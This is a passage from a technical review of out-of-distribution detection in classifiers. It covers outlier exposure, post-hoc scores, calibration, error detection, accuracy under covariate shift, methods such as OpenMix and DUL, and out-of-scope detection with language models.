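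The test sets are also easier than images from an orchard would be. All the known images are close-ups of leaves from one collection, and all the unknown ones come from elsewhere, so a network could do very well by learning to recognise that collection. The tests include no leaves from other crops and no unknown apple diseases, which are the inputs an orchard owner would most need the system to reject.

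The comparison should also include a stronger post-hoc score than one based on the softmax output. When *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* measured the distance to the five nearest training images in the ordinary classifier's features, AUROC on flowers was 81%, almost as high as with OE. The features already separated flowers from leaves, but the softmax output didn't reflect this. After fine-tuning with energy margins, the same distance gave an AUROC of 98%, so outlier training improved the features as well as the score.

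OE's effect on accuracy also depends on what else happens in training. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied networks whose weights combine many earlier snapshots from the same training run. Their CIFAR-100 accuracies were:

| Training | Without OE | With OE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.94% | 73.94% |
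| Learned average of snapshots | 72.55% | 69.94% |
| The same, with a correction to dominant weights | 75.04% | 72.69% |

OE left classification accuracy unchanged in ordinary fine-tuning and lowered it by about two and a half points with both kinds of averaging. The identical accuracy in the first row calls for some caution, since two separately trained networks would rarely get exactly the same number of images right. The detection gains were small. With fine-tuning and MSP, OE raised AUROC from 77.0% to 79.4% on house numbers, from 73.2% to 74.4% on textures and from 72.5% to 75.3% on scenes. Changing the score helped far more on textures, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 86.6% on the network trained without outliers. On scenes, it had an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

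### Post-hoc scores on modern classifiers

That unevenness is the main weakness of post-hoc scores, and their performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* varied only the training recipe for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. The particular pairing of recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. A score that performs best on a published benchmark may therefore do poorly on a company's own network.

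Higher accuracy does not prevent this. Among recipes less accurate than the standard 76.2%, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to show that accurate classifiers are bad at detection but means that detection cannot be expected to improve automatically with accuracy. Recipes that blend training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, squeezed the features together and made known and unknown inputs overlap more.

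For such networks, the paper recommends scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, because they depend less on how strongly individual features respond. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks but varied a lot, while GRAM came second and varied less. The advice is less reliable for near-OOD inputs. Two of the paper's four groups of unknown images, one of digits and clothing and the other of artificial test patterns, are very unlike photographs of objects but count as much as the harder groups. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues on the standard ImageNet network, GRAM had a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% and KNN 71.1%, both below MSP's 76.0%.

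### Large pretrained image models

Another alternative to joint training is to pretrain a network on a huge image collection. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and DINOv2 learns from photographs without any labels. Zhang and colleagues compared both with a network trained only on ImageNet, using the same transformer architecture for all three. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on its features, was better than the ImageNet network in every detection test and also more accurate. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, with no clear difference on near-OOD ones. Transformers with ordinary ImageNet training had shown no clear advantage over ResNets, so the improvement seems to come from the pretraining.

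*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that CLIP and DINOv2 outperform ImageNet-trained networks by a large margin. On one set of closely related categories, DINOv2 with KNN had an FPR95 of 17.2% and CLIP had 29.9%. Captions often leave out the fine details that distinguish such categories, which may be why CLIP does worse on them.

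These models still fail on difficult unknown images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation set, tested 21 post-hoc scores on each of eight networks. Scores from the Mahalanobis family performed best on six networks, but by small margins. On DINOv3-7B, a much larger successor of DINOv2, the best score was only 2.8 points ahead of the next. The paper concludes that neither a stronger network nor a better post-hoc score is enough.

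One of its results suggests that information about outliers helps even without retraining. Models like CLIP compare an image with words, so a developer can add a list of words for things outside the known classes. This improved on the best ordinary score for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, and the choice and number of words mattered most. The words play a similar role to training outliers, but a developer can change them in minutes.

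These comparisons don't show how much outlier training would improve a model such as DINOv2. Measuring that would require training the same pretrained network with and without outliers, then testing both versions on unknown images from a different source. Until that is tested, a developer who starts from a strong pretrained model can probably expect outliers to help less than they did in small networks trained from scratch.

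### Language models and out-of-scope requests

In dialogue systems, a prompted large language model can both recognize intents and detect out-of-scope inputs. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes prompts that list the possible intents and define an extra out-of-scope label. The models, including LLaMA-3 70B, received no task-specific training.

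A large language model can catch many more out-of-scope requests than a small fine-tuned classifier. On the assistant requests in CLINC150, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) found that Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%, with comparable accuracy on the known intents. But Claude also raised more false alarms. We can work out how many from the paper's F1 scores for out-of-scope detection, which were 85.0% for Claude and 73.0% for RoBERTa. For every 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the test, Claude caught 856 and wrongly flagged about 160 in-scope ones, while RoBERTa caught 581 and wrongly flagged about 10. With a stricter threshold for accepting requests as in-scope, RoBERTa would catch more and raise more false alarms, so part of Claude's lead may come from how readily each system flags a request.

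The rejection threshold is easier to set with a classifier. A prompted model that returns only a label gives developers no score to adjust, which makes it harder to keep the false acceptance rate under a fixed limit. But prompts make it easy to change the list of intents. On a second application with different intents, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored exactly 0%, while Claude scored about 94% on both applications. Joint training makes such changes harder in one particular way. If a company launches a service for requests it used to reject, the network has to unlearn treating them as outliers.

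Language models can also learn to reject out-of-scope requests without real outliers. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on known requests alone, making an outlier from each by removing the correct answer from the list of options. Given a question about the weather, the model should choose Weather if the options are Weather, Music and Calendar, but answer "out of scope" if they are Music, Calendar and Shopping. These examples teach the model to recognize when no option fits, but they don't include the fragments and garbled sentences that real users produce.

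A well-chosen threshold on a small classifier remains a serious option. *AutoIntent* (2025), a tool that builds text classifiers automatically, did better on CLINC150 with tuned confidence thresholds than rival tools that treated out-of-scope requests as an extra class. But the tools used different classifiers, so the thresholds may not explain the difference.

### A worked choice for two developers

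**With real outliers.** A company runs a request classifier with 95.0% accuracy and has thousands of logged requests that it could not serve. It trains a joint version and compares it with its best post-hoc score, setting both to accept 95% of known requests. To see whether the detector copes with new topics, it keeps some topics out of the training outliers. The results below are invented:

| | Post-hoc | Joint |
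|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known requests | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Unknown requests accepted: familiar topics | 30% | 12% |
| Unknown requests accepted: new topics | 30% | 42% |

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 requests are unknown, and four fifths of the unknown ones are on familiar topics. The joint version accepts 180 of the unknown requests instead of 300. Its lower accuracy causes at most 45 extra mistakes on the 9,000 known requests, since the system rejects some of those anyway. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the joint version is better by at least 75 requests.

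Whether joint training is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. If half of the unknown requests are on new topics, the joint version accepts 27% of them. This prevents only 30 false acceptances, which may not make up for the 45 extra mistakes. With the original mix of topics but only 2% of requests unknown, it prevents 24 false acceptances and causes up to 49 mistakes. A company that considers a false acceptance three times as harmful as a mistake would still choose joint training in the second case, because 24 × 3 is more than 49.

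**Without real outliers.** Another developer has a classifier for 200 kinds of object, trained in the standard way, and no record of what users will photograph. SCALE is the better start here, with MSP and KNN as alternatives if it does not suit the network. The developer could instead download other ImageNet categories as outliers and train with OE, but the OpenOOD results suggest that this would lower accuracy by about half a point, match SCALE on near-OOD images and trail it by five points on far-OOD ones.

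The developer still needs unknown photographs to choose between the scores, though far fewer than for training. With 300 photographs from several sources, a false acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a score that accepts half of the photographs, but not to distinguish 30% from 32%. If all the scores do badly on objects that resemble the known ones, the developer can try the same scores on DINOv2 features before collecting outliers for training.

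## Checking calibration, error detection and accuracy on shifted inputs

A jointly trained network can have normal accuracy and a high AUROC and still do worse in use than the classifier it replaces. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with Outlier Exposure (OE). The share of unknown images it accepted fell from 42.0% to 6.6%, while accuracy on ordinary test images went from 96.1% to 96.0%. But when they added random noise to the known test images, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary classifier. Joint training can also distort a network's confidence scores and make its mistakes on known inputs harder to detect. Developers have to test for each of these problems separately.

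### Calibration with and without unknown inputs

Hendrycks and colleagues found that OE greatly reduces calibration error, but half of their test inputs were unknown, and they counted every answer to an unknown input as wrong. Before testing both networks, they applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T and so changes the confidence but not the predicted class. They chose T for each network on held-out known inputs. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

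| Known classes | Ordinary classifier | With OE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 | 4.8 |

Even a perfect classifier could be right on only half of these inputs. A network does well on this test largely by having low confidence on unknown inputs, which OE trains it to do. The results don't show how well either network is calibrated on known inputs alone.

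Hendrycks and colleagues also state that training with OE from scratch gives better calibration than fine-tuning. They cite root-mean-square calibration errors of 6.15% and 9.50%, but these are identical to the FPR95 values they give for the same two networks, and their own table has 9.3% for the fine-tuned network. The cited errors look like a copying mistake, so the claim needs a fresh test.

On known inputs, OE tends to make a network underconfident. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tracked a wide residual network during training on CIFAR-10 and found that OE significantly lowered its average confidence on correctly classified images. The formula for a perfectly fitted OE network explains why. Suppose 90% of the training examples resembling a certain photograph are known images, and 95% of those are dogs. With ten classes, the network should give "dog" a probability of 0.9 ×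 0.95 + 0.1/10, or 86.5%. This is close to the actual share of dogs in the mixture, 85.5%. But if the network receives only known images, "dog" is right 95% of the time, so 86.5% is too low.

Ten invented inputs show how calibration can improve on the mixture and get worse on the known inputs. The calibration errors use two bins, split at 50% confidence.

| | Ordinary classifier | With OE |
|---|---|---|
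| Confidence on four known inputs, classified correctly | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Confidence on one known input, misclassified | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Confidence on five unknown inputs | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Calibration error, known inputs | 0 points | 15 points |
| Calibration error, all ten inputs | 35 points | 17.5 points |

Both networks are right on 80% of the known inputs. The ordinary classifier's average confidence on these inputs is also 80%, so its calibration error there is zero, while the OE network's average confidence is 65%. Across all ten inputs, the ordinary classifier has an average confidence of 75% but is right only 40% of the time.

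The share of unknown inputs determines which network is better calibrated in use. If the confidences stay as in the table, OE reduces the overall calibration error only when more than about 23% of inputs are unknown. When 5% are unknown, the error is 3.5 points for the ordinary classifier and 15.3 points for the OE network.

Temperature scaling can correct most of this underconfidence. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over nine other classes, a temperature of 0.8 raises an unknown input's confidence only from 20% to 23%, but raises a known input's from 65% to 79%, which is nearly all the confidence it had before. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their improvements after such a correction, so the improvements don't depend on leaving the network underconfident. But a single temperature can't correct each class separately. If some known classes resemble the outliers more than others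 do, those classes may stay underconfident while the rest become overconfident.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried rescaling the confidence. A softmax over K classes can never give its top class less than 1/K, even on pure noise, so they replaced the confidence p with

$$\frac{p-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

With ten classes, this rescaling turns a confidence of 10% into zero and 55% into 50%. It reduced the OE network's root-mean-square calibration error from 9.3% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, where 1/K is only 0.5%, the error stayed at 6.9%.

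### Controlling confidence during training

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a correction into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{tr}}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max_k p(k\mid x)\big]\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{out}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\tfrac1K-p(k\mid x)\Big|$$

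Training has two stages. The first uses cross-entropy alone until the network reaches a training accuracy $A_{\text{tr}}$ that the developer considers sufficient. The second fine-tunes the network with the full loss, keeping $A_{\text{tr}}$ fixed. If $A_{\text{tr}}$ is 95% and the average confidence on known inputs has dropped to 85%, the middle term of the loss is $0.01\lambda_1$ and pushes confidence back up. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a large $\lambda_1$ from the start could slow learning, because the term holds confidence down while the untrained network's accuracy is low.

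Accuracy on held-out known inputs would be a more sensible target than training accuracy. Large networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly, even when they get a quarter of new images wrong. The middle term then pulls average confidence on the training images towards 100%, which does nothing to prevent overconfidence on new ones. The term also controls only an average, so a network could satisfy it by being overconfident on difficult inputs and underconfident on easy ones.

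Like OE, the last term pulls predictions on outliers towards uniform probabilities, but it sums the absolute differences between the two. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer this because half the sum, the total variation distance, is a true distance between distributions, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not. The gradient matters more for training, however. For the bottle that the animal classifier called a cat at 93.6%, the gradient on the cat logit is 0.12, compared with 0.60 for OE. It shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 100%, so the outliers classified most confidently get the weakest correction. Even so, Papadopoulos and colleagues report better detection than OE on both images and text.

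Developers should first measure each network's calibration on held-out known inputs and note whether its confidence is too high or too low. They can then fit the temperature on one part of the held-out data and measure calibration again on another. They should also measure calibration with unknown inputs mixed in at the share expected in use, since a test with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs can favour a network that would be worse calibrated in practice.

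### Catching the classifier's own mistakes

To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Zhu and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers on known inputs and count the share of wrong answers that also pass. OE raised that share for all three of their networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: OE | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: OE |
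|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| Wide residual network | 30.2% | 38.8% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet | 38.6% | 45.9% | 62.8% | 70.4% |

The ordinary wide network misclassifies about 409 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the OE network makes as many mistakes, about 35 more of them pass the threshold. This difference does not show up in AUROC, which was 93.1% both with and without OE. OE makes errors harder to separate from the less confident correct predictions, and a system that rejects only a few known inputs has to set its threshold in that range.

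Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to compressed features. They measure compression by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class centres. For example, if training reduces the first distance from 4 to 2 while the second stays at 10, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Tighter classes leave more room between them for unknown inputs, which helps detection. But a misclassified cat image is already close to the dog images, and training that pulls the dog images together can pull it in too. The features then contain less information about which images were difficult. Zhu and colleagues measured lower ratios with OE and higher ones with their own method. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that compression causes the problem, since the training methods also differ in other ways.

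The formula for a perfectly fitted OE network suggests another cause. Suppose one known photograph shows an unusual but unmistakable dog, and another shows an animal that could be a cat or a dog:

| Photograph | Chance of being known | Top class probability if known | OE confidence, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dog | 70% | 99% | 72% |
| Cat or dog | 99% | 75% | 74% |

An ordinary classifier would be much more confident about the unusual dog than about the ambiguous photograph. A classifier trained with OE is more confident about the ambiguous photograph, although it is far more likely to misclassify it. This would happen even without compression, because OE combines unfamiliarity and ambiguity in one number. A network with a detector head has a separate output for each and avoids this problem, though training on outliers could still compress the features that both outputs share.

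Post-hoc detection scores are also poor at catching mistakes. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, the energy score missed 39.1% of the errors and ODIN missed 62.0%, compared with 30.2% for MSP. But post-hoc scores don't change the classifier, so a developer can use energy to detect unknown inputs and MSP to catch mistakes. OE changes the weights, so a developer who wants the original MSP has to run the old network as well.

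### OpenMix

To train on outliers without this cost, Zhu and colleagues gave them a background class and blended them with known images. Each blend is

$$\check{x}=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\tilde{x}$$

where x is a known image, $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier and λ is a random share. The label has the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% bottle gets a target of 70% for "cat" and 30% for the background class. The network trains on these blends together with ordinary known images, and in use its confidence is the highest probability among the known classes.

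The blends train the network to assign lower confidence when an image contains only part of the evidence for a class. The rest of the probability goes to the background class, so the network doesn't have to spread it over other animals. The blends are also closer to difficult known images than a plain photograph of a bottle is.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on ResNet-110:

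| Training | CIFAR-10: errors accepted | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: errors accepted | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3% | 94.3% | 65.7% | 73.3% |
| Background class, no blending | 40.0% | 94.0% | 65.8% | 71.4% |
| Blending, with a uniform target for the outlier's share | 61.8% | 93.8% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| OpenMix | 39.6% | 95.0% | 64.2% | 75.8% |

Blending with a uniform target was harmful, which supports the view that OE's target is part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, the background class alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction in accepted errors. Adding blending mainly improved accuracy, which also leaves fewer errors to detect.

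On the wide network, OpenMix reduced the share of errors accepted from 30.2% to 22.1% on CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 56.6% to 55.0%. With ResNet-110, OpenMix also raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions from 73.3% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe corruption.

Error detection can also be improved without outliers. FMFP, an earlier method that does this by looking for weights whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly, let through 25.2% of the errors on the wide CIFAR-10 network. Adding OpenMix to FMFP lowered that share to 18.8%.

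However, OpenMix loses much of OE's ability to detect unknown inputs. The table compares methods on the wide CIFAR-10 network, and the last column averages results over six sources of unknown images.

| Method | Errors accepted | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 39.1% | 25.5% |
| Logit normalisation | 46.1% | 13.0% |
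| OE | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

With the other two networks, OpenMix detected unknown images less well than the energy score on an ordinary classifier. It accepted 39.7% of them against 34.0% on ResNet-110, and 32.8% against 30.0% on DenseNet. OpenMix is better described as a method for catching mistakes that also helps somewhat with unknown inputs, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a unified method for both tasks.

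The better choice depends on what the system receives. Suppose 10,000 known images arrive, the OE network makes as many mistakes as the ordinary one, and the two thresholds behind the table are close enough to treat as one. These are the wrong answers that would pass:

| Unknown images | Ordinary classifier, MSP | OE | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 164 | 162 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 194 | 231 |

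OpenMix accepts fewer wrong answers than OE when there are fewer than about 700 unknown images. If one of the two kinds of error is more harmful than the other, developers can weight the counts by the costs used earlier for rejection.

Developers can test for this drawback without unknown inputs. They set each network's threshold to accept 95% of its right answers on held-out known inputs, then compare how many wrong answers pass. They should compare both the number and the percentage, because a network that makes fewer mistakes can still let through a larger share of them. The main difficulty is collecting enough mistakes. If 30% of 400 mistakes pass, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, and a classifier with 95% accuracy needs about 8,000 labelled inputs to produce 400 mistakes.

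### Accuracy on inputs that have changed

Noise, blur or a new camera can cause covariate shift in known inputs. If a detector learns to treat any unfamiliar appearance as a sign of an unknown class, it will reject these inputs, and the classifier may also label them less accurately. Zhang and colleagues give a theorem that connects detection to this problem. For the confidence loss, with expected values over shifted known inputs and over unknown ones,

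$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shift}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]\ \ge\ C-\sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unk}}\Big[\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x)-\log K}\,\Big]-2d$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Its lowest value is log K, so the square root is zero when the network gives all classes the same probability. C is a constant. The distance d is the largest amount by which two networks' predictions can differ more on the shifted inputs than on the unknown ones. Both networks come from the family under consideration, such as all networks with the same architecture.

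The proof has three steps:

1. A low outlier loss means that predictions on unknown inputs are close to uniform.
2. If d is small, networks in the family can't treat shifted inputs very differently from unknown ones. Predictions on shifted inputs must therefore also be close to uniform.
3. A nearly uniform prediction gives the correct class a low probability, so the cross-entropy on shifted inputs is high.

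The theorem limits cross-entropy but does not limit accuracy, and a classifier can be right with low confidence. For example, a classifier that gives "dog" 11% and each of nine other classes about 9.9% labels a photograph of a dog correctly, though its cross-entropy is 2.2.

The assumption that d is small is also stronger than it looks. If the labels are certain and the family includes a network that always gives uniform probabilities, C is at most 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes. The bound is then above zero only if d is below 0.4. But if the family also contains a network that does what developers want, with confident predictions on noisy dogs and uniform ones on bottles, d is at least 0.9. This is because its predictions differ from the always-uniform network's by up to 0.9 on the noisy dogs and not at all on the bottles. The bound then falls below zero and rules out nothing. The theorem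 covers the case where no network in the family can tell shifted inputs from unknown ones. It doesn't show that good detection must reduce accuracy when some network can tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues defend a small d by pointing out that some unknown images look very much like known ones. That is true of the hardest near-OOD images, but their CIFAR experiments used house numbers, textures and scenes as unknowns. A network that can recognise noisy images of dogs could presumably tell them from house numbers, so the accuracy losses in those experiments need another explanation, such as what the network learned from its outliers.

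### Which changes do the damage

The effect of OE depends heavily on the kind of shift and the choice of outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images with two sets of outliers. ImageNet-RC is a shrunken version of the full ImageNet collection, and TIN-597 is the OpenOOD benchmark's set of 597 ImageNet categories. The table gives classification error.

| Change to the images | Ordinary classifier | OE with ImageNet-RC | OE with TIN-597 |
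|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

OE nearly doubles the error on glass blur with one set of outliers and more than doubles the error on compressed images with the other, but it slightly improves accuracy when the contrast changes. Each network may have learned some trace of how its outliers were processed, so that a corruption leaving a similar trace makes known images look like outliers. That would explain the results better than a general conflict between detection and robustness. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but developers can by processing both sets the same way and repeating the measurement.

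Energy margins also reduced accuracy on noisy images, from 87.4% to 79.0% with ImageNet-RC and to 83.7% with TIN-597. Zhang and colleagues argue that energy training tends towards uniform predictions because its gradient is largest for the highest logit. With ImageNet-RC, the entropy of the predictions on shifted images did rise sharply, from 0.11 to 1.05 (an even split over ten classes would give 2.30). With TIN-597 it rose only to 0.14, but accuracy fell by almost four points, so increased uncertainty can't be the whole reason for the drop in accuracy.

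On larger images, OE caused almost no loss of accuracy on shifted inputs. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes and the other 800 as outliers, accuracy on shifted images was 74.8% both with and without OE. But OE also helped detection much less, lowering the share of unknown images accepted from 58.2% to 53.6%. Using the ordinary classifier's highest logit as the score gave 51.6% without retraining.

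A smaller outlier weight is the cheapest remedy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with several weights:

| OE weight | Error on noisy images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

A weight of 0.0005, a thousandth of the usual 0.5, gives most of the detection gain with less than half the loss in accuracy. The absolute numbers are uncertain, since the main experiment with a weight of 0.5 had an error of 27.4% on noisy images. The pattern still qualifies the earlier advice to use a weight of 1, which was based on accuracy on ordinary images and on networks trained in full. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier should try much smaller weights and test on shifted images before choosing one.

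### Keeping the class prediction

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), trains the network to flag an outlier as unfamiliar without changing the class probabilities it predicts. The network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. For cat, dog and horse, outputs of (180, 10, 10) and (18, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The smaller outputs spread the distribution more widely around those averages, so the spread can signal an unknown input.

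Training starts from a finished classifier. For each outlier, it compares the current spread h and class probabilities p with the values $h_0$ and $p_0$ from before fine-tuning. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\lambda\max\big(0,\ h_0(x)+m-h(x)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

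The λ term no longer applies once the spread has grown by the margin m. The γ term penalises any change in the class probabilities. If the model gave the bottle a 94% probability of being a cat before fine-tuning, it should still give 94% afterwards, but with a much wider spread.

DUL is closely related to energy training. In the ImageNet version, the outputs are exponentials of the logits (with negative logits set to zero), and the unfamiliarity score is their sum. The logarithm of that sum is minus the energy, apart from the treatment of negative logits. DUL therefore changes the overall level of the logits but not the differences between them. Ordinary energy margins allow this but don't require it.

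Zhang and colleagues also added the γ term to OE and to energy margins. These are the CIFAR-10 results with ImageNet-RC as the outliers:

| Training | Accuracy: ordinary images | Accuracy: noisy images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| OE | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| OE with the γ term | 96.1% | 87.4% | 29.6% |
| Energy margins | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
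| Energy margins with the γ term | 95.2% | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| SCONE | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

With OE, the γ term restores accuracy on noisy images but removes most of the detection gain, because OE pushes the probabilities on outliers toward uniform while the γ term keeps them near their old values. Energy margins don't conflict with the γ term, and combining the two works nearly as well as DUL. A developer who already trains with energy margins can therefore get most of the benefit by adding one term, but will lose about a point of ordinary accuracy.

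DUL is designed to keep class probabilities confident on unknown inputs, so it doesn't improve mixed calibration as OE does. Software that reads the class probability must also check the unfamiliarity score. The CIFAR tests included no near-OOD images. On the ImageNet classes, which had harder test sets, DUL accepted 49.1% of unknown images, only 2.5 percentage points fewer than the highest-logit score on the ordinary classifier.

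SCONE, the 2023 method that adds a safety margin to WOODS, is meant to balance detection against accuracy on shifted inputs. In the table, on CIFAR-100 with the same outliers, its accuracy on noisy images was 56.7%, only slightly above the ordinary classifier's 56.0%, and it accepted 47.6% of unknown images, compared with 22.3% for OE. The comparison puts SCONE at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn from wild data that can include shifted inputs, and Zhang and colleagues left such inputs out of its training.

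Their theory doesn't cover networks with a separate detector head. Training such a head doesn't directly constrain the class probabilities of outliers, so it might avoid some of the damage. It could still cause damage through the shared layers, and only a test on shifted inputs would show whether it does.

### A wider criticism of detection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar loss in a separate experiment. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with and without TIN-597 as outliers, and averaged three runs of each. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 corruptions and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other datasets with the same kinds of object. OE reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests, and also reduced it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

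The choice of collections may have enlarged the loss. All the STL-10 images, many of the CINIC-10 images and the TIN-597 outliers come from ImageNet. A network trained to treat shrunken ImageNet photographs as unknown would do badly on both collections for that reason alone. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about photographs from a new camera.

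Li and colleagues' main argument, which applies to the whole approach, is that a classifier learns whatever features separate its known classes, and those features need not separate known inputs from unknown ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A classifier can also be uncertain about known inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. Detectors could hardly tell these photographs from unknown images, with AUROCs of about 60%.

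To estimate the error that no score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of known and unknown images. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unknown images was more than five points below 100%, a shortfall they call irreducible. But a linear classifier can only find linear boundaries, so a more flexible score might do better with the same features.

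The criticism applies most strongly to post-hoc scores, because joint training can change the features. A detector head also addresses Li and colleagues' objection that detectors estimate the wrong quantity, since it estimates $p(i\mid x)$ directly. However, joint training can't remove the dependence on the training outliers.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a background class is the most natural fix, but they consider it unrealistic when each new unknown input is different. In their test, they trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Two categories of outlier are very few, and adding more brought large gains in the earlier experiments on diversity. The test shows that a narrow set of outliers fails,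 but not how well a broad set would work.

They advise developers to decide in advance which changes the system should handle and which it should reject, and this advice holds regardless of how that argument turns out. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants its classifier to keep working, not to flag every image as unfamiliar.

To test for this, developers can apply realistic changes to held-out known inputs, such as blur and compression for photographs or recognition errors for spoken requests. They should then measure how many inputs the system both accepts and classifies correctly, since accuracy alone misses cases where the classifier is right but the detector rejects the input. The threshold should be chosen on ordinary inputs, because a deployed system receives no signal that the images have become noisier. With 2,000 changed images, a developer can measure a difference in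 accuracy between two networks to within about two points. Results for each kind of change matter more than the average, as the glass blur and compression figures show. If a change is so severe that the classifier is wrong half the time, though, it may be better to reject those inputs and pass them to a person.

### Deliberate changes

An attacker can choose changes to an image that do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can make a detector reject a known image or accept an unknown one. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains classification and detection jointly to resist both attacks. During training, an algorithm searches for the small changes to known images and outliers that most alter the network's output, and the loss penalises their effect.

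Such training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. To limit this, HALO adds an idea from earlier work on robust classification. It doubles the change and trains the network to give the label that an ordinary classifier would assign after the original, smaller change. The network then learns to ignore small changes while staying sensitive to large ones.

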